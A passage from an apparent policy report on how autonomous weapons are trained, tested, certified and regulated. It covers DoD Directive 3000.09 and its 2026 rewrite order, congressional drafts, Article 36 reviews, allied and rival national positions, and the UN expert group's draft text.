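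Wood also acknowledges several problems with the comparison. Soldiers can become too attached to machines meant to spare human lives. One soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a bomb-disposal robot. Wood suggests pairing soldiers with the software and installing it in a vehicle only before deployment, so that they can lose the vehicle without losing their partner. Unlike dogs, networked weapons can also repeat one error across a whole force. A software error may point to a larger fault, whereas a dog's mistake is often a one-off. Wood offers only a sketch of the proposal, leaving the practical details to later work with policy-makers and the military.

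Other objections seem at least as serious. A handler's instincts improve only with feedback, and a drone that destroys itself on impact may provide none. Retraining can also change a drone's software overnight, much more than learning a new command changes a dog. And an army that uses cheap drones by the thousand could not afford to send every operator to the developers for months. It could send a few experienced operators and have them teach the others, though they would pass on facts about the weapon more easily than instincts.

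Neither Wood nor Hawley and colleagues present an experiment comparing these approaches for autonomous weapons. Drill seems the best way to teach the abort command, because seconds matter and the correct action is always the same. Coached practice seems better for teaching the decision whether to launch, and even a modest number of hours should help if the scenarios are hard and the feedback is honest. The handler proposal is most convincing as a way to train instructors.

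### Training programmes in practice

The Army's attempt to improve Patriot training shows how reforms can fall short. According to Hawley, the Army accepted after 2003 that the system was not always right. It taught crews to query the computer's classifications and added incidents like the shootdowns to their training. But as of 2017 it had not made courses substantially longer, and most changes were additions to an older curriculum. Crews still left hands-on jobs before they became fully proficient. Errors recurred in later tests, as Hawley and colleagues had feared in 2006 they would if instructors merely copied the surprises of the last war. Hawley does not compare error rates of crews trained before and after the reforms, so the training may have helped without solving the problem.

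More recent American orders concentrate on bringing drones into service quickly. In 2025 the Pentagon told all the services to include drone operations in their training from 2026, according to SOFX's *Pentagon orders overhaul of US drone policy*. In the order, Hegseth compared small drones to munitions rather than expensive aircraft and called them consumable. The comparison makes sense for buying and replacing drones, but a cheap drone may still need costly training if it selects its own targets. As SOFX describes the training requirement, a unit could meet it by teaching soldiers to fly drones, without showing that anyone can predict what an autonomous one will attack.

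Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November 2026 set a 4 December deadline for directing the services on career fields and ratings (Navy job specialities) for robotics. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating by October 2027. Separate careers could help with the rapid turnover that Hawley criticised, because people could stay with these weapons for years. Vincent's report does not describe course length, syllabus or use of simulators. The deadline has only just passed, so no evaluation of any resulting training can exist yet.

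The services could build an evaluation into the new careers from the start. They could test one group of trainees before and after the new course, test a comparable group that takes the existing course, and test both again six months later. The most useful measures would be how well trainees predict the weapon's errors in new scenes and how many wrong attacks they stop. Course completion rates would be easier to report but would not show whether anyone understands the weapon better.

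### Recertification after software updates

An update can make a weapon more accurate but its crew worse at catching its errors. Suppose the old software makes 20 errors in 1,000 scenes. The crew know its usual errors and catch 15, so five get through. The new version makes only 12 errors in 1,000 scenes, but eight are of an unfamiliar kind. The crew catch three of the four familiar errors and one of the eight unfamiliar ones, so eight get through. A test of the software alone would show accuracy rising from 98 to 98.8 per cent, but not that more errors get past the crew.

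The directive requires retesting the weapon after such changes, but it does not make an operator's certificate lapse. An operator could therefore hold a valid certificate after an update has made the weapon's failure modes different from those taught in the course.

One remedy is to put the software version on the certificate and require a short test after any update that changes how the weapon recognises targets, stays within its limits or displays information. Engineers can run the old and new versions on the same recorded scenes and pick out those where the results differ. If the results differ in 60 of 2,000 scenes, a crew could study 40 of them and predict the new version's behaviour in the other 20, which might take a morning. The test would miss any new behaviour that does not appear in the recorded scenes, so an update that adds a new operating state would need a longer exercise.

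Recertification is hardest to maintain in wartime, when an army may change its software every few days to counter new decoys. Withdrawing crews from the fighting for each change could cause more deaths than it prevents. A commander might have to choose between old software that the crew understand and new software that works against the decoys. Until the crew pass the short test, the commander could limit the new version to a smaller area, a shorter search and places with no civilian traffic nearby.

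Certificates should also expire after a fixed time, even if the software stays the same. Hawley observes that operators lose proficiency when automation does most of the work. An enemy can also introduce new decoys in the meantime. The case for recertifying commanders is just as strong, because a commander who relies on last year's error rates can send a well-trained crew to the wrong road.

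## How do United States rules and doctrine limit use?

The law of war, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, doctrine, procedures, rules of engagement and weapon safety rules all restrict an American commander's decision to launch an autonomous weapon, even where test results look good and the commander has current error rates and a certified crew. Of these, only the directive was written specifically for autonomy in weapons. In June 2026 the White House ordered a rewrite of it, but no new version seems to be public as of early December, so the January 2023 text still appears to apply.

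### One launch under six sets of rules

Suppose a brigade wants a drone to search for enemy troop carriers along a desert road. The drone can cover 100 square kilometres and search for an hour.

The law of war applies whatever the commander's orders are. Military lawyers have reviewed the drone as a type of weapon, but the commander still has to judge whether each launch would be lawful at that place and time. Congress can add limits by statute.

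Under the directive, senior officials approve such a weapon for particular missions, surroundings, targets and expected countermeasures. If they approved this one for use against armoured vehicles in open desert, the approval would cover the road but not the town at the end of it.

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff publishes joint doctrine for operations involving several services, and each service also writes its own. Doctrine for this drone might advise commanders to launch only if someone has observed the traffic within the past hour. Commanders can normally depart from doctrine for a good reason, but they have less freedom with autonomous weapons because the directive requires the heads of the combatant commands, who run American operations around the world, to use these weapons consistently with doctrine.

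The unit's procedures then require a second person to check the search area's coordinates and the software version. Weapon safety rules deal with the risk of accidents, so they might forbid the crew from arming the warhead until the drone is 500 metres from the launcher. The rules of engagement for this operation allow attacks only north of a river and more than two kilometres from any village.

The drone may now search a 12-kilometre stretch of road. The commander also knows that a market near the road closes at 4 p.m., when families will drive home. The legal duty to take precautions covers the market even though no directive, manual or order mentions it, so the commander launches at 2 p.m. with a 20-minute timer.

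Different authorities set these rules, and the rules change at different speeds. A headquarters can rewrite its rules of engagement in an afternoon, while the Pentagon took ten years to replace the first version of the directive. If the headquarters lifts the river limit, the senior officials' approval still extends only to the edge of the town. A commander in a hurry could easily assume that the latest permission is the only one needed.

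### The directive does not require a human in the loop

The Department of Defense directive sets out how officials can approve weapons that choose their own targets. It does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each strike, although many people believe that American policy does. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office in 2023, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

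The directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders can exercise most of that judgement before they launch a drone that searches a road. Having a person approve each strike does not guarantee good judgement. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 decided to fire, but they relied on an icon that misidentified the aircraft.

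The directive requires the weapon to keep to the time and area of search that the commander and operator intended, but it also sets no maximum for either. A commander who intended a drone to search for targets across a whole province for a week would comply with this clause, so the senior reviews, the rules of engagement or the law of war would have to prevent such a search.

### Two reviews by senior officials

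Most autonomous weapons need approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

At the first review, officials mostly examine plans. They verify that the design will allow appropriate human judgement and keep engagements within the intended time and area. They also check that the weapon's method of selecting targets and the forces' plan for using it together account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The review also requires a test plan and a preliminary legal review. If a search drone's design has no timer, adding one is easier at this stage than later.

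By the second review, officials should have results to check from the tests and training. They also check the final legal review and whether crews can understand the controls. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The forces need a way to notice later changes in surroundings, data or use that could cause failures. Refusing approval is harder at this stage because a service may have spent years and a lot of money on the weapon.

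The directive defines fielding as making a weapon, including a prototype, available for operational use. A service therefore cannot avoid the second review by calling a deployed drone experimental. A working group of testers, lawyers, engineers and military staff advises the reviewers and can tell a service whether its weapon needs senior approval. A substantially changed version of an approved weapon needs both reviews again.

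### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Pentagon replaced it in January 2023 with a text that Horowitz called "not a major policy change". The department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and Horowitz told reporters that this requirement prompted the release.

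Klare (2023), writing for the Arms Control Association, thought the update seemed designed to make it easier to bring autonomous weapons into the arsenal, partly by clarifying the review process. An expert interviewed by Breaking Defense also thought the old process had been unclear about whom to approach and how to begin. A clearer process probably does make weapons easier to field, but it also gives programme managers less excuse for skipping the review.

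The Department of Defense's 2012 text differs from its successor in several ways that matter to users.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| What testing, training and doctrine must do | "Ensure" that weapons work as anticipated | Give "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Supervised defence exempt from senior review | Defence of crewed platforms and installations, without selecting people as targets | Also covers defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and weapons sited away from what they defend; only equipment as targets |
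| Semi-autonomous weapon on a drone that loses contact | Must not select new targets by itself | No separate rule |
| Urgent waiver | Cannot lift the legal review | Contains no such exception |

The area limit is the most useful addition for a commander because, under the 2012 wording, a drone that finished its search on time but had drifted into the next valley would have met the requirement. "Sufficient confidence" is a weaker standard than "ensure", but it better reflects what trials can prove.

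Senior review and testing partly make up for the missing rule on lost contact. If engineers build a drone to keep hunting for new targets after jamming cuts its link, the drone has an autonomous mode and needs senior review. If a fault causes the same behavior, testers should find the fault. But the 2012 rule gave designers a direct prohibition, which an operator could have learned in one sentence.

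### Exemptions and the urgent waiver

Several kinds of weapon do not need senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if nobody intends them to operate in an autonomous mode. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or mass attacks are also exempt if their targets are equipment. The 2023 text extends this exemption to the defence of drones and uncrewed vessels on operations. The last exemption covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment.

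Weapons exempt from senior review still need testing, training, a legal review and approval through the ordinary process for buying weapons. Officials should record why a weapon is exempt before development and again before fielding. The exemption depends on intended use. A supervised gun that defends a ship qualifies, but the same gun would need senior review if the Navy intended it to attack other ships without supervision.

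In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews of a weapon, and any of the three officials who conduct them may request a waiver. The 2023 wording still requires the services to test the weapon, train its operators and obtain a legal review. After a waiver, however, the officials no longer have to confirm that the service has done this work properly.

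The waiver clause sets no expiry date, so a weapon fielded under a waiver in the first month of a war could still be in use two years later without a senior review. Congress addressed waivers in the defence act for 2026, and the Institute for Law & AI lists that provision among the most important for government oversight of AI.

### What combatant commanders must do

The heads of the combatant commands must use a fielded weapon in ways consistent with its design, testing, certification, operator training, doctrine and procedures, and with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous. If officials approved a drone as semi-autonomous, a commander cannot let it choose its own targets just because jamming has made the operator's video useless. That use would need specific approval from the senior officials unless it fell under an exemption.

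The directive does not specify how closely operating conditions must match test conditions to be "consistent" with them. Suppose a weapon was tested in open desert and the next operation is in dry scrubland with scattered trees. The light and the targets are the same, but nobody has measured how often branches hide half a vehicle, and local farmers drive a type of lorry that was not in the trials. Officers could disagree about whether these conditions are consistent with the testing, and therefore about whether to launch.

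Commands could settle such cases with a written comparison of the tests and the mission. A planner would list each important difference, and the commander would sign beside each one and either give a reason for accepting it, set a tighter limit to compensate for it, or refuse it. This would take a few minutes for a planned launch. For a ship's gun, the captain would have to do it before the voyage for each area the ship expects to enter.

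### Is the standard too vague?

Liang points out that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. One reviewer might think choosing a drone's area and duration is enough, while another might want an operator watching the video throughout.

Defenders of the wording reply that no single definition could fit such different weapons. If a person had to confirm every target, a ship's gun would be useless against a salvo of missiles, but a rule loose enough for the gun would be far too loose for a drone over a town. This is a good reason to keep the general standard flexible, but reviewers could still define it for each weapon they approve by writing down which decisions a person must make, when, and with what information. Crews could then learn those requirements, and later reviewers could use them as precedents.

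The directive also does not require the Pentagon to publish which weapons officials have approved or refused, which are exempt, or how often the deputy secretary has granted a waiver. The reviews provide some internal accountability, because senior officials have to approve each weapon and take responsibility for it. Secrecy about a weapon's weaknesses is reasonable, but annual totals of approvals, refusals and waivers would reveal almost nothing useful to an enemy and would at least show whether officials ever refuse a weapon.

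Some of the most serious accidents involved exempt types of weapon. Patriot was in automatic mode when it killed the Hornet's pilot, and in that mode it closely fits the description of supervised defence. The armed forces have decades of experience with such weapons, which are built to stop incoming missiles, and a crew member can intervene. Those are persuasive reasons for exempting a gun on the open sea, but less persuasive for a missile battery in crowded airspace.

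The 2023 extension to uncrewed vehicles is harder to justify. It makes sense to accept some risk of a wrong shot when a missile is heading for a ship with 300 sailors on board, because waiting too long could kill them all. If the missile is heading for an empty drone boat, waiting too long would lose only the boat, while a supervised weapon defending it could still hit a friendly or civilian aircraft. The case for a senior review therefore seems stronger for the drone boat than for the crewed ship.

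### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review the new version every year. The memorandum does not require publication, so the Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it. Outsiders therefore cannot compare any new clauses on testing, training and human judgement with those in the 2023 version.

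In the memorandum, President Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the military's adoption of AI, while rivals built autonomous weapons with little concern for human oversight. He argues that AI can protect American troops and make operations precise enough to reduce harm to civilians. He directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets this as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed.

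Delays in fielding a weapon can lead to deaths. If an army loses two vehicles a week to an enemy that a new drone could stop, it loses 26 vehicles and some of their crews during a 13-week review. But neither the memorandum nor the directive gives figures for how long the senior reviews take, and slow contracts or a shortage of test ranges could cause much of the delay. The deputy secretary can already waive the reviews in urgent cases, so supporters of removing them altogether would need to show that the waiver is too slow or too rarely available.

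The memorandum requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and calls for rigorous testing, standard test methods and a test range for national security uses of AI. It also bars companies from materially changing an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval, which should make it less likely that a supplier's update will invalidate test results unnoticed.

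Some autonomous weapons may not meet the memorandum's definition of controllability, which is being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A ship's gun with an alert crew meets this definition, but a drone that searches for targets for an hour under heavy jamming does not during that hour. The Pentagon would have to explain whether limits on the drone's operating time and area count as enough control. The memorandum does not mention human judgement over the use of force. Its section on accountability deals with free speech, privacy and other civil liberties, and makes commanders responsible for protecting them. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's references to constitutional rights and civil liberties as "lip service".

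A week after the memorandum, the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) sent Defense Secretary Hegseth six questions about the rewrite, several of them concerning allies. Gallego worries that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians or friendly troops in a country that hosts American forces, so that the host government restricts or closes American bases. This risk gives the Pentagon a military reason to test carefully, in addition to the humanitarian one. A weapon that an enemy can fool once a year might be tolerable if each mistake only wasted one missile, but not if a single mistake could lose American forces the use of an airfield. Gallego also asked whether allies receive briefings about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body, has staff dedicated to preventing and responding to civilian harm.

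Others want the rewrite to cover more software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the AI that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right, with its own doctrine, tactics and training. This would close a gap, because a wrong recommendation from headquarters software can lead to a mistaken strike even if the weapon works perfectly. It could also send many more programs to the same few senior officials, whose reviews the administration may want to shorten. A lighter review for software that only recommends targets would reduce that problem, but officials would then have to decide when software is effectively making the decision because crews almost always accept its recommendations.

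### The Senate committee's proposed law

The directive is department policy, so a new administration can replace it and the deputy secretary can waive parts of it. A statute would be harder to change. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules for autonomous weapons and military AI in its draft of the annual defence bill. Liang links Congress's interest to unease about the administration's changes to AI policy. In January, Hegseth had required AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then took coercive measures against Anthropic, an AI company that refused to drop contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

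The committee's draft mostly follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. It also takes substantial parts from a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly aimed to keep human authority over lethal force. The draft still urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and it would write the existing review process into law.

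The committee keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but spells out some of what it requires. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and stop it. The weapon must have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control and provide enough data for people to monitor it. These rules suit weapons that stay in contact with their crews. Their effect on a drone that has lost its link would depend on whether a weapon must allow supervision throughout its flight or only when communications work. Under the stricter reading, the armed forces could not use such drones where jamming is heaviest, even though operating under jamming is one of the main reasons for building them.

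The draft also requires records of the data and logic behind target selection. If a drone destroys itself on impact, these records would help investigators only if the drone transmits them before it strikes, which heavy jamming may prevent. The crew could still save the target profile, software version, search area and timer settings before launch. Investigators could then run the same software with those settings on images of the vehicle the drone hit and see whether it makes the same mistake.

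A repository of incidents would collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are valuable because they are more common than disasters and the crew can usually still explain what happened. The repository also needs to record how often units use each weapon and in what conditions, because a list of incidents alone does not give an error rate. Twelve near misses would be alarming in 200 flights but might not be in 20,000. Units will report fewer near misses if they expect to be punished for them, and the drop in reports could look like an improvement in safety.

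The committee's House counterpart approved a shorter version, which would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues but would leave more decisions to the department. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House draft also called for guidelines on AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions to use force. The existing directive does not cover such software unless it is part of a weapon system.

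Both chambers released new versions of the bill on 8 December 2026, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*. The Senate committee's rules do not bind the Pentagon until Congress passes a final bill, and it is not yet settled which of them will become law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on related matters. One covers the operational test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, which became a pressing subject when the Pentagon removed the office's reports from its website. Others cover a repository for test and evaluation, an alternative testing route for certain programmes, and requirements for the autonomy of uncrewed surface vessels.

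A statute would also make training more stable. If the Pentagon revises the directive every year, as the president has ordered, instructors and doctrine writers may have to update their material just as often. Minimum requirements in law would let them teach some rules that do not change with each revision.

### Who would write the doctrine?

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could bring much of this work together. Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 that an officer of four-star rank, the highest in peacetime, would lead it (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft bill describes a similar robotics command that would develop doctrine, organise joint training and prepare forces, which would then operate through the other combatant commands. Liang reports that the committee wants to require this command,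 but the committee's own summary describes the bill as permitting it.

A single command could give every service the same list of tested conditions for a drone they all use. It could also collect lessons from each campaign, so that when a decoy fools one unit's drones, another unit is training with it a week later. *The Pentagon's autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new* (Tucker, 2026) argues that the command does not have to start from scratch. The shortcomings of Patriot training are an obvious place to begin.

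The command's leaders may find it hard to promote autonomous weapons and restrict them at the same time. Oliverio reports that the command's purpose is to address an acquisition system that has not kept up with technology, so Congress and the Pentagon may judge its leaders by how many weapons reach the troops. Those leaders would also have to write doctrine telling commanders where not to use the weapons. Independent testers could help by approving the list of tested conditions before it goes into doctrine, but the operational test office now has far fewer staff.

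The division of authority over doctrine and training also needs settling. The directive currently makes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs responsible for joint doctrine and each service responsible for its own doctrine and training. If the new command can only advise, an Army crew and a Marine crew might still have different limits for the same type of drone. A regional commander with both crews would then have to know which limits apply to each launch.

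## What do other countries and international law require?

The law of war binds both British and American forces, but each government gives its own instructions on testing, training and use, so the two could launch the same drone under different rules. Britain has also joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States signed but never ratified. Article 36 of that treaty requires its parties to check the legality of new weapons, including autonomous ones.

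### Weapons reviews under Article 36

A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", break international law. Each state has this duty, so a government that buys a drone abroad must review it even if the seller's government already has. More than 170 states are parties to the treaty that imposes the duty, including Britain, Australia, China and Russia. Türkiye is not a party, and in September 2026 it said, according to a United Nations transcript, that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. The Red Cross has long argued that every state needs to conduct reviews, because a government that has never examined a weapon cannot know whether its soldiers can use it lawfully.

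Reviewers normally ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military objective and limit its effects. A few days of testing on a range may answer the last question for a rifle, but for a drone that chooses its own targets, the answer depends on the target profile, the surroundings and the traffic. The words "in some or all circumstances" allow a conditional answer, so a reviewer might find the drone lawful against armoured vehicles in open desert but unlawful in a town. That restriction protects people in the town only if someone writes it into the doctrine or orders the unit uses.

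Ordinary performance tests may not give a legal reviewer the evidence they need. If a contract requires a recognition system to find 95 per cent of tanks, testers will measure how many tanks it finds. The lawyer also needs to know how often it mistakes buses, ambulances and tractors for tanks, what it does after losing its link, and how late a crew can stop it. A lawyer who joins the project after the trials may find that nobody tested the system on buses. A briefing listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, described procurement as the phase in which states conduct legal reviews and specify how people will interact with the weapon. The test plan therefore needs to cover the lawyer's questions before the government signs the contract.

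Article 36 sets no maximum error rate, so two competent reviewers could see the same results, say three wrong matches among 600 civilian vehicles, and disagree about whether the weapon is lawful on a busy road. They might disagree about the law, the statistics or how crews will use the weapon. Outsiders can seldom tell which, because states rarely publish their reviews.

The treaty does not require states to publish their reviews. A review may describe what a weapon cannot recognise, which could help an enemy, and it may contain a manufacturer's trade secrets. Governments may also fear that doubts in a published review would be cited in court. Britain and Australia have publicly described their procedures, but these descriptions do not show whether any weapon has failed a review. Surveys have found that only a small minority of the treaty's parties have formal review procedures. States could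 share more without exposing a weapon's weaknesses, for example by publishing the questions they ask testers but not the answers.

### Britain, Australia and NATO

Britain's main instruction is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers all military AI, from office software to weapons. Project teams have to verify, validate and test a system throughout its life, prepare people to work with it and name a senior officer responsible for its ethical use. JSP 936 implements a 2022 policy that requires AI systems to be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals" and calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. JSP 936 binds British defence personnel, but it is an internal instruction, not a statute, and the ministry can change it.

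The phrase "relevant individuals" is useful because an engineer, an operator and a commander need to understand different things. But "appropriately" is vague, like the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". A project team has to decide how much understanding is enough for each weapon, and British policy sets no minimum standard for showing that a particular commander has reached that level.

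In a 2019 paper to the UN expert group, Australia described its "system of control", a set of many controls that begin with design and continue through legal review, testing, training, rules of engagement, targeting directives and checks after an attack. The paper only informs other governments and is not binding, but many of the controls it describes bind Australian forces, some as treaty law and others as military orders.

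An advantage of the Australian approach is that one control can make up for a gap in another. If testers overlook a type of civilian lorry, a targeting directive that keeps the weapon away from main roads may still prevent a strike. But the controls are less independent when they all rely on the same test report. The lawyer, the instructor and the officer who writes the targeting directive could each work carefully and still repeat the testers' omission.

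NATO members adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. The principle of reliability calls for "explicit, well-defined use cases" and for testing within those use cases throughout a system's life. Another requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. These are political commitments, so each member has to turn them into orders for its own forces. Defining use cases is valuable because it ties the test evidence to a stated purpose. For example, an ally that borrows a drone tested for defending an airfield would at least know that the evidence doesn't cover hunting vehicles along a road.

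### Chinese and Russian official papers

China's best-known proposal, a 2022 paper for the expert group, divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous but is "always under human control", and people can suspend it at any time.

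Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five unacceptable features, so a ban on that category would probably forbid very little. The requirements for an acceptable weapon are much stricter. A drone that keeps searching after jamming cuts its link cannot always be suspended, even if it has a timer and a boundary, so it seems to fall between China's two categories. The paper sets out a negotiating position and doesn't cover how Chinese units should test a weapon or train its crew.

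Russia accepts that people must control autonomous weapons but wants each state to decide how. Earlier Russian papers to the expert group list possible methods of control, including limits on targets, time and area, testing in realistic conditions, and allowing only trained people to operate the weapons. Other governments propose similar methods, but there is disagreement over whether international rules should require them. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that such weapons can reduce the harm of war.

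The Australian and British documents give outsiders more to check than the Chinese and Russian papers do. But what a government publishes is only weak evidence of what it does, because it can publish a good procedure and ignore it in wartime, or run strict trials and keep them secret.

### The Red Cross position

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as any that target people. The treaty would limit the types of target other autonomous weapons may attack and the duration, area and scale of their use. It would also require that humans supervise these weapons and be able to intervene.

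The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people goes further than existing law. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations, because the law protects wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. It also expects that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of the weapons. Keeping civilians out, as on a fenced and mined border strip, would remove only part of the problem, because a soldier who crosses the strip to surrender may look the same to a heat sensor as one who crosses it to attack.

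The only objects the ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack are those that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. This would rule out attacks on civilian lorries that an army has borrowed, because a target profile based on a lorry's shape would still match the lorry after the army returned it to its owner.

### How limits make effects easier to foresee

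Limits on time and area reduce the number of civilians a weapon encounters. Suppose a swarm of drones searches 60 square kilometres for four hours, 480 civilian vehicles come into view, and the recogniser wrongly matches one civilian vehicle in 200 to a target. The expected number of wrong matches is 2.4, and the chance of at least one is about 91 per cent. If the swarm searches only 15 square kilometres for half an hour, and traffic is spread evenly over the area and period, it sees about 15 civilian vehicles. The expected number of wrong matches falls to 0.075, and the chance of at least one falls to about 7 per cent.

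The shorter search also finds fewer enemy vehicles, in the same proportion. Covering the original area and period would take 32 such searches, and if the commander launched them all, the expected number of wrong matches would again be 2.4. Shorter searches help because the commander can use fresh information to decide whether to launch each one. Suppose a market concentrates half of the civilian traffic in eight of the 32 searches. By skipping those eight, the commander gives up a quarter of the search and halves the expected number of wrong matches to 1.2.

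Limiting the scale of an attack caps the number of wrong strikes. Forty drones with the same software may all misidentify targets because of the same disguise. If the swarm must stop after three engagements until a person has checked the results, it can make at most three wrong strikes before that check. The commander can foresee that maximum without knowing the error rate, so the limit is especially helpful against tricks that nobody tested.

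Restricting a weapon to targets such as warships and tanks lowers its error rate, because few civilian objects resemble them, whereas many resemble an army lorry. Testers also have fewer lookalikes to cover, so the same number of trials gives stronger evidence about each.

All these limits reduce military effectiveness. An enemy missile launcher may hide for hours and come out for ten minutes, so a drone limited to a half-hour search will often miss it. Commanders will want longer searches for such targets, and the case for allowing them is strongest where there is little civilian traffic.

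### What the UN draft text asks for

The December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS contains most of these limits. It proposes that states ensure the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting its targets, duration, area and number of engagements. States should also prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission. They should be able to deactivate the weapon in time or build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself.

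Under the same draft, states should make sure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects in different circumstances. They should do this through testing and evaluation, "including realistic simulations", and through guidance and training for operators and the chain of command. They should also take measures against automation bias. The draft does not specify how many trials are enough, who should judge the results or how to test a commander's understanding.

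Nearly all of this uses the word "should". The ban on using weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit is firmer, but it refers to what the law of war already requires. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty, wanted every provision that prevents harm to become a legal requirement. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) called users' functional understanding of a weapon a key component of meaningful human control.

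Delegates also disagreed about the phrase "realistic simulations". The campaigners warned against relying on such simulations, while another delegation, quoted in a United Nations transcript, supported the phrase because it wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Both seem to have wanted harder tests, so the disagreement was partly about wording. The ICRC's summary shows that by July 2026 the draft called for testing in realistic and variable operational environments. The later wording is clearer, given the limits of simulation.

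A longer dispute concerned predictability. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3*, Russia in 2024 strongly opposed a paragraph requiring a weapon's effects to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, arguing that these are not legal categories. Russia had a point, because treaties on the law of war do not define an adequately explainable weapon. But an attacker who cannot predict a weapon's effects will struggle to apply the rules on distinction and proportionality. The words returned in the July draft, and a United Nations transcript records the chair's later explanation of why predictability had to cover effects as well as operation. A weapon can operate predictably and still have unpredictable effects, as a landmine does when its user cannot know who will set it off.

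On 3 September 2026, the group's chair circulated a revision that asked states to ensure that the weapon's use and effects *can* be understood. The earlier wording had asked states to ensure understanding, which the chair described as "difficult to ensure" in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, and the report kept this approach, according to the chair's later presentation of it.

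A state could meet the new wording with an excellent test report that the commander never reads. The old wording at least suggested checking what people understood. Nobody can guarantee what a commander understands, but states could have kept that aim by promising something they can measure, such as an exercise in which commanders predict a weapon's errors before they may authorise its use.

The chair also recorded the group's understanding that a weapon counts as autonomous because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. American exemptions from senior review, by contrast, depend partly on intended use. The group's definition leaves out attacks on a "specific group of targets". The chair explained that phrase much as the American directive does, as covering a particular formation but not a class of vehicle.

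Reactions to the final report were mixed. Switzerland had called the 3 September revision a minimum basis and a possible "landing zone". Austria complained that a few delegations had brought last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs were gone. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was enough to start negotiating a treaty. Türkiye accepted the report as a technical reference that creates no legal obligations, which is legally correct because the group had no mandate to write a treaty. The report could still influence national manuals, since officials who need a clause on testing or training now have one that every delegation has accepted.

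### The November 2026 review conference

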